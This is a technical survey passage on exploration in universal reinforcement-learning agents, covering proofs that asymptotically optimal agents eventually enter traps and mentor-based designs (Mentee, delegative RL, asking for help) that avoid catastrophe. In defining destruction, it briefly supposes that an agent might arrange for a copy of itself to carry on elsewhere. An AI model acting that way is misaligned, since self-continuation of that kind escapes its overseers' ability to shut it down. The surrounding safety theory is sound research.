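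Their theorem states that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded, as it is with geometric discounting. The proof uses the same limit on the total information as before:

1. Suppose that $\eta$ is 1 and that three-step expeditions always had an expected gain of at least 0.01 bits. At every step, the agent would have at least a one-in-a-million chance of completing one, and so an expected gain of at least $10^{-8}$ bits.
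2. Over an infinite life, this would add up to an infinite amount of information. A prior with finite entropy contains only a finite amount, so the expected gain must fall to zero. The same holds for every other length $m$.
3. The probability of exploring therefore tends to zero. The mixture's predictions for the next $m$ steps also become accurate for every policy, because even the most informative expedition has nothing left to reveal.
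4. With a bounded horizon, some fixed $m$ covers nearly all the discount weight at any age. The Bayes-optimal policy is then nearly optimal, and the agent nearly always follows it.

The bound behind this argument is very loose. If the prior has an entropy of ten bits and gives the true environment a weight of 1/1,024, the bound allows about three trillion steps at which a three-step expedition still has an expected gain of at least 0.01 bits.

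If the horizon keeps growing, the proof fails at the last step. The agent's predictions still improve over any fixed number of steps, but the horizon may grow faster than they improve. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would not be strongly optimal in that case and, more tentatively, that no agent would be.

"A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments" compares simplified versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in grid worlds where one cell gives a reward with probability 0.75 on each visit. The agents did about equally well on a 10 by 10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling on a 20 by 20 grid, probably because the agents could plan only six steps ahead. When Thompson sampling drew a world in which the reward was more than six steps away, it moved at random, whereas the other two still had a reason to visit new cells.

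### How a random agent avoids the 2011 theorem

Lattimore and Hutter's proof that strong optimality is impossible covers only deterministic policies. An agent that explores at random, for example with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, can explore infinitely often even though its chance of exploring in the next few steps tends to zero.

Randomness is not enough if the agent commits to a long exploration, because the agent's value drops as soon as the exploration begins. Of the agents discussed so far, only Inq chooses at random and can stop partway through an exploration.

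| Agent | Chooses at random? | Commits to long explorations? | Proven guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst policy | Yes | Yes | Weak, for deterministic environments and geometric discounting |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | Yes | In mean, for any discounting |
| BayesExp | No | Yes | Weak, if the horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | Yes | No | Strong, if the horizon is bounded |

The timing of exploration also matters. Suppose that pressing a button gives a reward of 0, but a press at step 2, 4, 8, 16 or any later power of 2 also permanently raises the reward for doing nothing from ½ to 1. An agent that presses with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will press infinitely often, but its expected number of presses at powers of 2 is only $\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \dots = 1$. It has a 29% chance of never pressing at any of these steps. If it hasn't done so by step 1,000, the chance that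 it ever will is about 0.2%.

Exploring more often does not solve the problem. If the agent explored with probability $1/\ln t$ at step $t$, it would press the button at infinitely many powers of 2, but it could still miss a button that works only at steps $2^1$, $2^4$, $2^9$, $2^{16}$ and so on. In the curiosity paper, Cohen and colleagues note more generally that for any such schedule, some events may be too rare to catch.

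An agent guided by information gain explores more when there is something to find. Suppose Inq gives weight 1/100 to the environment in which the button works at powers of 2, and otherwise expects it never to work. Pressing at a power of 2 then has an expected information gain of 0.08 bits, however late the press comes. With $\eta = 1$, Inq presses with probability at least 8% at each power of 2, so it is certain to press at one eventually.

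Kim and Lee's agent AIQI explores at a fixed rate, so it doesn't miss rare events in this way. But this constant exploration also means its gap never goes to zero.

### Optimism in finite classes

If the class of environments is finite, an agent can be strongly optimal without choosing at random or seeking information. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) applies the principle behind UCRL2 to arbitrary environments. If the environments are deterministic, the agent picks the one that offers the highest value among those consistent with its history. It then uses the optimal policy for that environment until an observation rules the environment out, and picks again.

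Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so the agent eventually settles on one that nothing contradicts. From then on, it gets exactly the value it expected, which is at least the best attainable value in the true environment, because the true environment was among the options. With 100 environments and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value falls more than 0.01 short of the best attainable value on at most about 4,600 steps in total.

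The history may never rule out a random environment completely, so the agent discards any environment under which the history is less than $z$ times as probable as under the best-fitting one. Bad luck can make the agent discard the true environment. With 100 environments and $z = 0.0001$, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99%.

In an infinite class of environments, the optimistic agent can fail by exploring too much. In the earlier example, three "down" actions in a row may begin to yield a reward of 1 at any step. However often the agent has failed, the class still contains an environment in which it would succeed within the next few steps, so it keeps trying. If the reward never appears, the agent plays "down" forever and earns nothing.

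### What exploration costs

Agents that explore forever can earn much less expected discounted reward under the prior than the Bayes-optimal policy. In Leike and colleagues' example, one arm gives 0.99, one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the remaining 99 give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never looks for the best arm, because it would give up many rewards of 0.99 to gain 0.01 per step.

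A Thompson sampler never pulls the safe arm, because that arm is not the best in any of the 100 possible bandits. If it draws a new bandit at every step, it pulls about 50 useless arms on average before it finds the good one. After 100 steps, it has lost about 50 units of reward, while the Bayes-optimal agent has lost 1. The Thompson sampler catches up after about 5,000 steps. If it instead follows each draw for 44 steps, it loses about 2,200 units and needs about 220,000 steps to catch up.

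The prior can also make a Thompson sampler nearly identical to AIXI. A universal mixture can itself be one of the environments in the class, and its weight then never changes. If that weight is 0.99, the sampler follows the Bayes-optimal policy on 99% of its draws. The theorem still applies, because the other 1% of draws provide the exploration that AIXI lacks.

Thompson sampling and BayesExp also explore different things. If one arm is known to give ½ and another gives an unknown reward between 0 and 0.4, Thompson sampling never pulls the second arm. BayesExp pulls it to learn the exact reward, even though this can't change which arm is better. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* criticises information-seeking exploration for requiring the agent to understand even the parts of the environment that it knows give low reward. In *Exploration Potential*, Leike (2016) proposes a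 measure of exploration that takes rewards into account, and shows that exploring enough by this measure is necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality.

But an agent that considers only policies that might be optimal can miss efficient ways to explore. Suppose that, besides the 101 arms, there is an action that gives a reward of 0 and displays the number of the best arm. BayesExp would take it immediately, since it yields 6.64 bits in one step. Thompson sampling would never take it, because somebody who knew the environment would have no use for it. Optimistic agents have the same weakness. Leike and colleagues describe a known case in which the most efficient way to explore is to take actions that are clearly not the best.

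### Recoverable environments

An agent that never stops exploring never stops making mistakes. Whether its regret per step vanishes depends on how well the environment allows it to recover. Leike and colleagues call an environment $\mu$ recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0.$$

The formula compares two agents that both act optimally from step $t$ onward. Before then, one acted optimally and the other followed whichever policy $\pi$ makes the difference between their expected values largest. The environment is recoverable if this difference goes to zero as $t$ grows. A bandit is recoverable because earlier pulls do not affect the rewards the arms give later. In the two-door environment the difference stays at 1, so it is not recoverable.

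Geometric discounting makes this condition very hard to meet. In a corridor of ten rooms where only the last room gives a reward, 1 per step, an agent in the first room needs nine moves to get there. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, compared with 1 for an agent already in the last room. The difference stays at 0.61 however long the agent has been running, so the corridor is not recoverable, even though any mistake in it can be undone in at most nine steps. Under geometric discounting, an environment is recoverable only if the agent can undo its mistakes faster and faster as time goes on.

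A growing horizon removes this difficulty. With discount weights of $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the nine moves account for 4.4% of the remaining weight at age 10,000 and 0.45% at age one million, so the difference tends to zero. If the horizon grows without limit, every finite communicating MDP is recoverable, even if the agent sees only part of the state.

A growing horizon does not always help. The button that works only at powers of 2 always becomes available again, but the wait grows in proportion to the agent's age. An agent that has not yet pressed it at step 1,500 has to wait until step 2,048. If the horizon grows only like $\sqrt t$, most of it eventually fits between two powers of 2, and the environment is not recoverable.

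### From a vanishing gap to vanishing regret

Leike and colleagues prove that a policy's regret per step tends to zero in $\mu$ if the policy is optimal in mean there, $\mu$ is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than time.

The proof compares the agent with a competitor, the policy that earns the most in $m$ steps. Recoverability implies that, after enough steps, the best attainable value is on average nearly the same for both. The competitor's actual value can't exceed this best value, and the agent's is close to it because the agent is optimal in mean. So for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a step $t_0$ after which the competitor's expected value exceeds the agent's by less than $\varepsilon$.

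This compares discounted values, whereas regret is a plain sum of rewards. But adding up the values at successive steps nearly gives the plain sum. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward at step 100 counts with weight 0.1 in the value at step 100, with weight 0.09 in the value at step 99, with weight 0.081 at step 98 and so on, which adds up to almost exactly 1. The two sums differ only near the start and by about one horizon at the end. For other discount functions, one has to weight the values before adding them. The result is

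$$\frac{R_m}{m} \le \varepsilon + \frac{t_0}{m} + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}.$$

As $m$ grows, the second and third terms tend to zero, the third because the horizon grows more slowly than $m$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the regret per step also tends to zero. With the discount weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t_0 = 10{,}000$, the bound on regret after ten million steps is about 0.014 per step, or 140,000 in total.

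The condition on the horizon excludes discount weights of $1/(t(t+1))$. With these weights, an agent can be optimal in mean and still, infinitely often, spend a fixed share of its life so far on a single exploration. Thompson sampling does this in the example with the long runs of "down".

Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in every countable class, so every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable. The theorem gives no rate, because $t_0$ depends on how quickly the agent's gap shrinks. Leike and colleagues think a general bound on that speed is unlikely to exist for classes as large as the computable environments.

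## The same exploring agents in environments with traps

Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq never stop exploring, so in an environment with traps they may eventually enter one and be unable to leave. Leike and colleagues remarked in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because the trap might contain "hidden treasure". Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this remark in their paper on curiosity. Their theorem applies to every agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, however the agent explores.

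### Events that happen or become inaccessible

The theorem states that, for any event $E$, with probability 1 either $E$ happens or it becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event is a set of possible histories, such as those in which a robot falls down the stairs. It is accessible if the agent keeps getting opportunities to bring it about. More precisely, there must be:

- a context $\tau$, which is a set of histories that a program can recognise (such as "the robot is at the top of the stairs") and which occurs infinitely often;
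- a computable deterministic policy $\pi^E$, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$, such that following $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from $\tau$ brings about $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$ every time.

For the delivery robot from the first section, the context is "at the depot with a parcel", the policy is to take the direct route, $k$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The same $\varepsilon$ has to work for every opportunity. If the risk at step $t$ were $1/t^2$, destruction would count as inaccessible, even though an agent that took the risk at every step from 2 onwards would have only a 50% chance of surviving.

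Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event that the agent is destroyed. They leave "destroyed" undefined because any definition would invite objections. For example, an agent that stops receiving rewards might have arranged for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere. The theorem holds for any definition that lets us determine from a finite history whether the agent has been destroyed.

They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They concede that this would be the wrong word for a chess program, but an agent that acts in the physical world generally needs abilities that it could also use to destroy itself. An autopilot that can no longer crash the aircraft, for example, can hardly be steering it. But the formal condition is broader than the word suggests. If somebody fences off the only cliff in a robot's world, the robot becomes "incapacitated"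 without losing anything it needs.

### The "try everything" lemma

The theorem rests on a lemma. Let $\pi$ be any computable deterministic policy, $C$ any recognisable context that occurs infinitely often, and $m$ any number of steps. Then, with probability 1, a strongly optimal agent infinitely often follows $\pi$ for $m$ steps starting from $C$. The lemma's only assumption about the true environment $\mu$ is that the agent's value there does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1.

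The proof is easiest for a trial that lasts one step:

1. Suppose the lemma is false. Then for some number $n$, there is a positive probability that the agent makes exactly $n$ trials in its whole life, although $C$ keeps occurring.
2. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until trial $n+1$, and from that trial onwards gives a reward of 1 at every step. It is computable, because a program can recognise $C$, run $\pi$ and count the trials.
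3. As long as the agent has made no more than $n$ trials, $\mu$ and $\nu$ produce the same percepts with the same probabilities. The agent therefore has the same positive probability of stopping at $n$ trials in $\nu$. If it does stop, the chance that it is about to make another trial tends to zero, so its value in $\nu$ approaches its value in $\mu$, which stays below 1 by some margin.
4. But whenever $C$ occurs after trial $n$, one more trial would be worth 1 in $\nu$. The gap therefore fails to close in $\nu$, which contradicts strong optimality.

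The proof for longer trials is by induction on their length. If the lemma holds for trials of $m-1$ steps, the agent reaches the last step of an $m$-step trial infinitely often. In an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent completes one more trial, taking that last step is worth 1 immediately, and the same contradiction follows.

This generalises the example with two doors and the option to wait. As in that example, it makes no difference how implausible the agent finds $\nu$.

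### From infinitely many trials to certain destruction

If destruction stays accessible, the lemma applies to the policy that can cause it, so the agent makes infinitely many non-overlapping trials of $k$ steps. Each trial destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so the probability of surviving $N$ of them is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. If each trial has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 100 trials with probability 37% and 1,000 trials with probability 0.004%.

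A strongly optimal delivery robot can therefore be destroyed on the direct route even if it does not prefer that route. It may take the safe route on nearly every trip, but it has to keep checking whether the direct route has become highly rewarding.

The theorem gives no timescale, and the trials can be very far apart. Suppose that at each step $t$, an agent has probability $1/t$ of taking an action that has a 1% chance of destroying it. It takes this action about 14 times in its first million steps and has an 87% chance of surviving them. It will certainly be destroyed eventually, but it has an even chance of lasting about $10^{30}$ steps.

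An agent that explores at a constant rate is likely to be destroyed much sooner. Kim and Lee prove that their agent AIQI eventually comes within 0.1 of the best attainable value, with a discount factor of 0.9, if it explores at random on at most 0.1% of steps. Suppose it explores on exactly 0.1% of steps and has two actions, one of which has a 1% chance of destroying it each time the agent takes it. It then takes the dangerous action on at least 0.05% of steps, so we can show without the lemma that its chance of surviving a million steps is at most 0.7%.

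### No Heaven

Cohen and colleagues call the assumption about the true environment "No Heaven". Formally, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) < 1.$$

Without it, step 4 of the proof fails, because an agent that already expects nearly the highest possible reward forever has nothing to gain from another trial. Operators could in principle use this to make an agent safe by giving it maximal reward forever and letting it recognise their decision to do so. The agent could then stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this would basically amount to freezing its policy.

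The assumption allows the agent to receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. If its rewards alternate between 1 and 0, its value with a discount factor of 0.9 never exceeds 0.53. The assumption also holds if rewards in the true environment never exceed 0.99, since the hypothetical environments in the proof can still give a reward of 1. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even where the assumption fails.

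### Weak optimality and a gap in the proof

The paper's second theorem covers weakly optimal agents, whose gap must vanish only on average. For these agents, $E$ happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, where regular access means that the opportunities make up a lasting share of the agent's time. The top of the stairs counts if the robot spends 1% of its life there. A bridge that opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on does not count, so a weakly optimal agent may eventually stop crossing it, whereas a strongly optimal one has to keep crossing.

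The earlier proof still works for trials of one step, but the proof for longer trials in the paper's appendix has a gap. The paper concludes that the agent stands one step short of an untried reward only finitely often, but the proof shows only that this cannot happen *regularly*, which is a weaker claim.

An example shows that the conclusion can fail. Suppose action A always gives 0.95 and action B always gives 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. A weakly optimal agent can test every other pattern of actions but refuse to play B twice in a row as long as it keeps seeing these rewards. Even if a second B unlocked a reward of 1 forever, playing B twice would be worth only 0.9, less than the 0.95 from A. Just after a first B, the second would be worth 1, so the agent would fall short of the optimal value there, but it can play B so rarely that its average shortfall still vanishes. If two Bs in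 a row destroy the agent, it is never more than two steps from destruction, yet it survives forever.

A stronger assumption restores the result. If the agent's value stays below $\gamma^{m-1}$ by some margin, an $m$-step trial that might lead to heaven is worth more than the agent's current behaviour from the first step, and the one-step argument works again. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a value of ½, this covers trials of up to seven steps, because $0.9^6 = 0.531$. The example with A and B does not affect the theorem for strong optimality, which requires the gap to close even at rare moments.

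### What follows for learning agents

Theorists already knew that agents designed for low regret in communicating MDPs fall into traps when there are any. Plaut and colleagues likewise write that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. Cohen and colleagues consider their own result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, yet agents that meet it still end up in traps.

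But the proof requires the agent to do well in a broad class of environments. For every $n$, the class must contain an environment in which the first $n$ trials don't lead to heaven and the $(n+1)$th does. If the delivery robot's class contains only environments in which crowds are dangerous and the direct route is never better, the robot can be asymptotically optimal without ever entering a crowd. The theorem rules out an agent that does well in every computable environment and also stays safe in a dangerous one. An agent with a narrower class may be safe, but only if the true environment is in that class.

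In the online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected, roughly, that the agent has to prepare for the laws of physics changing tomorrow, whereas people know they won't. The reply was that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic uncertainty involves the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Slowing research in an area where a discovery might be catastrophic would be the safe option.

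This is a fair reply about the dilemma, but it does not show that asymptotic optimality is a good criterion. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. Because he never jumped, he did not meet the standard of asymptotic optimality, and few people would want an agent that did.

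### An agent that weighs the risk

A Bayesian agent can decide that another trial is not worth the danger. Suppose it has a safe reward of ½ at every step, and gives probability $w$ to the next trial leading to a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise the trial gives 0 and, in the dangerous version, also has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. In that version, one trial followed by a return to the safe reward is worth

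$$w + (1-w)\times 0.99\,\gamma \times \tfrac12.$$

The table shows how large $w$ has to be for this to exceed ½.

| Discount factor | Needed $w$ without danger | Needed $w$ with a 1% danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.99% | 1.95% |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 1.09% |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 0.99% |

Because of the danger, the threshold can't fall below about 1%, however patient the agent is. In the section on Bayesian agents that stop exploring, a growing horizon made the agent retry action 1 after every failure. If each trial also carried a 1% danger, the agent would stop for good once the remaining chance of success fell below about 1%.

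An agent that stops exploring can survive. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayesian agent in that section gives up after at most nine failed trials. If each trial carried a 1% risk of death, it would have a 91% chance of surviving all nine. But its caution depends on its prior, as in the example of the two doors. In the online discussion, Cohen thought that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but that nothing guarantees it will find the right balance.

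An agent can also be cautious without settling on a probability that the world is dangerous. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that considers both a safe and a risky family of worlds and chooses the action with the best worst-case value. In bandit experiments with traps, this agent had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents when the world was fairly safe.

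### A criterion still in use

Asymptotic optimality remains a standard goal for universal agents. Kim and Lee (2026) describe the strong version as one of the strongest forms of optimality in the field, and prove a slightly relaxed form of it for AIQI. The relaxation does little to keep the agent out of traps, since an agent that has to come within 0.1 of the best value must still look for heaven whenever its own value stays below 0.9. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to make AIXI asymptotically optimal. Without this exploration, AIXI may miss a better reward, but in an environment with accessible traps, adding it would make the agent keep risking its own destruction.

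It is unclear what weaker guarantee could take its place. A participant in the online discussion concluded that even weak optimality is too strong, and asked what else one could prove without falling back on maximising expected reward. He suggested comparing the agent with the best policy in some limited class that excludes policies with the right answer built in. But he could not find a suitable class, because even a class as restricted as the polynomial-time policies contains one that opens the right door by luck.

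## Agents that ask a mentor before taking risks

One can also compare an agent with the policy of a trusted mentor, such as a human pilot or an older program, that it can consult while it learns. At any step, the agent can let the mentor choose the action, and so learn about an unfamiliar situation without risking a guess of its own. This makes some guarantees possible even where mistakes are permanent.

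### Mentee

After their theorem about destruction, Cohen and colleagues introduce an agent called Mentee. On most steps, Mentee acts as AIXI would, and it explores only by letting the mentor act. Its design is similar to Inq's, but Inq looks for the most informative plan it can find, whereas Mentee estimates how much it would learn from the mentor's behaviour.

Mentee keeps one set of weights for the possible environments and another for the possible policies of the mentor. Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ be the information about both that it expected, $k$ steps ago, from leaving the mentor in control for $m$ steps. It defers to the mentor with probability

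$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The coefficients add up to 1. The terms with $k$ above 0 keep the probability up for as long as the lesson would take. If three steps with the mentor promise enough information to reach the cap, the mentor acts with probability at least 1/36 at each of the three steps, and at all three with probability at least 1/46,656.

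Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about Mentee, both with probability 1:

$$\beta(h_{<t}) \to 0, \qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \ge 0.$$

Mentee therefore asks less and less often, and its value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. The theorems require that the classes contain the true environment and the mentor's policy, the prior has finite entropy, and the effective horizon is bounded.

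The first proof follows the proof for Inq, with the mentor replacing the explorer, and it requires a bounded horizon for the same reason. Once Mentee has learned all it can from the mentor, it correctly predicts the results of both the mentor's policy and its own. If its own policy earned less, Mentee would predict this and switch.

Neither theorem guarantees that Mentee is safe. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it can still enter a trap while following its own plan. In the example of the two doors, no lesson can have begun before the first step, so only the terms with $k=0$ contribute to the probability of deferring to the mentor, and they add up to at most 0.645. Mentee therefore opens a door on its own judgement with probability at least 0.355, and since it has no evidence yet, it has at least a 17% chance of choosing the bad door in one of the two environments. The second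 theorem still holds afterwards, because the mentor could get no reward behind that door either.

Mentee also learns less from the mentor than one might expect, because it treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent. Its beliefs about the environment depend only on observations and rewards, so if the mentor avoids the same spot a hundred times, that gives Mentee no reason to think the spot is dangerous.

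### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid. Some cells, all at least five moves from the start, had dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its mentor. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

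Mentee's lead over the mentor shows that Mentee used what it had seen. Mentee goes back to dispensers that the mentor walks past, although its approximate planner was slow to do so after the mentor had led it away.

Mentee's lead over the other three agents is less informative. They had no mentor, so the comparison mostly measures the value of knowing where the traps are. The large penalty magnifies the difference, since one run in 20 spent in a trap lowers the average by 1.5 per step, twice the reward from a dispenser. Testing Mentee's rule for when to ask would require comparing it with other agents that can ask the same mentor.

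The prior probably helped too. All the agents initially considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A trap's penalty per step is 40 times the size of a dispenser's reward, so an agent that maximises expected reward has a strong reason to stay off cells it doesn't know. This made Mentee's own plans cautious in a way that the theorems do not guarantee. The experiment shows that the design can work with a good mentor and a suitable prior, on one type of small map.

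### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy proves a stronger guarantee in a narrower setting. The agent has a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, all MDPs with the same finite set of states and the same known rewards. Each hypothesis also specifies how the mentor (Kosoy's "advisor") would behave if that hypothesis were true. This agent, unlike Mentee, can therefore use the mentor's choices as evidence about the environment.

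The mentor must be "$\varepsilon$-sane", which means that in every state:

- it never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap;
- it takes some long-term optimal action with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

A sane mentor can be bad at the task. In a bandit with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, no action is dangerous, so a mentor that picks an arm at random is $\varepsilon$-sane for any $\varepsilon$ below ½. Its average reward is 0.5 per step, while the best policy averages 0.8. An agent that always deferred to this mentor would never close the gap, so the agent has to learn to do better than its mentor.

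Kosoy's algorithm is Thompson sampling, with a new draw at the start of each interval of fixed length, and three further rules:

1. Before each action, check whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action in the present state. If so, let the mentor act instead.
2. When the mentor acts, use its choice of action as well as the new state to update the weights.
3. Discard every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If the drawn hypothesis is among them, take only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and defer when there are none.

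The agent defers only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so each answer gives it information on the order of at least $\eta\varepsilon$. With $N$ hypotheses, the agent can gain at most $\ln N$ in total, so the expected number of deferrals is of order $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$. For ten hypotheses, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 2,300, up to a constant factor.

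Without the third rule, the agent would have to defer as long as an action was dangerous under even the least plausible hypothesis. Discarding hypotheses lets it take calculated risks, but it may discard the true one, with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$, and then have no protection against traps.

With suitable settings, the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of deferrals grows only like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. This regret includes whatever the agent loses in a trap. As the agent becomes more patient, the regret and the share of the horizon spent deferring both approach zero.

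The constants are large. The regret bound also contains the factor

$$\Big(N^6\,\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\varepsilon + A\big)(\bar{\mathfrak t}+1)\Big)^{1/4},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar{\mathfrak t}$ measures how much a mistake that is not fatal can cost. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar{\mathfrak t} = 10$, the factor is 132. Even if the remaining constant is 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only when $1/(1-\gamma)$ is about three trillion steps. The algorithm also has to know the discount factor in advance.

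### Avoiding catastrophe by recognising the unfamiliar

A surgical robot never sees exactly the same situation twice, so a finite list of hypotheses is hard to justify for it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) don't use Bayesian beliefs and instead let the agent judge how similar a situation is to earlier ones.

At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who then acts according to a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of the payoffs, so the regret is

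$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The goal is for the total regret, not just the regret per step, to vanish as $T$ grows, because even a small risk makes a catastrophe nearly certain if the agent takes it often enough. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

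To use an answer again, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

With $L = 1$, copying the mentor's answer from an input 0.01 away changes the chance of survival by at most one percentage point. The inputs can be any numerical description of the situation. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually call for the same treatment. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a description that records only the size violates the assumption, and the agent would need one that gives the two spots inputs that are far apart.

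Even with this assumption, an agent that asks too rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and the other carries a risk that rises from 0 at the edges to $L/(2f)$ in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next, so the mentor's answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

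Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections then receive no question, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 steps. It guesses wrong in about half of them, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0025%. These risks add up to about 11.25, so the agent survives with a probability of about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, one can choose a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than $T$, and the worst-case regret then tends to 1.

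The construction works only if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily intricate, so the positive result limits the class of policies the mentor may use. In one version, the class must have finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every combination of answers. Rules of the form "act if the reading is above some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule acts on the lower of two readings but not on the higher. This version also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated in any one place. If an adversary may pick each input, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner.

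The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a test for unfamiliar inputs:

1. It keeps weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and draws a policy according to the weights. This method is called Hedge.
2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. Otherwise, it looks for an earlier unfamiliar input, close to the present one, for which the mentor chose the action that the drawn policy now proposes. If there is one, it takes that action. If not, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

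Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the test in step 3 limits the risk each mistake adds. Over a million steps, with inputs described by a single number, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that add a risk of about 0.0001 each, for a total of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $n$ numbers per input, the regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, again up to logarithms.

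Both the number of questions and the regret increase steeply with $n$. Over a million steps, the formula for the number of questions gives 100,000 when $n$ is 1 and about 720,000 when $n$ is 10, while the formula for the regret rises from 0.01 to 0.52. This is because the agent has to collect examples throughout the space of inputs, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of that space.

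When they presented the work in 2025, Plaut, Zhu and Russell defined regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two products. This is a stricter standard if the mentor is unlikely to survive. If the mentor survives with probability 1% and the agent with probability 0.5%, the original regret is 0.005, but the difference in logarithms is 0.69.

### High reward as well as survival

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still earn no reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* extends the result to MDPs with rewards, infinitely many states and irreversible transitions. Regret is again measured against a mentor who starts from the same state. The assumption about similar inputs now covers the transitions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the next states must change by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states.

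Their algorithm has the same structure as before. The proof reduces the new problem to the old one by splitting the regret into two parts:

- **Worse states:** the agent may end up in states from which even the mentor would earn less.
- **Worse actions:** the agent may do something less rewarding than the mentor would in the same state.

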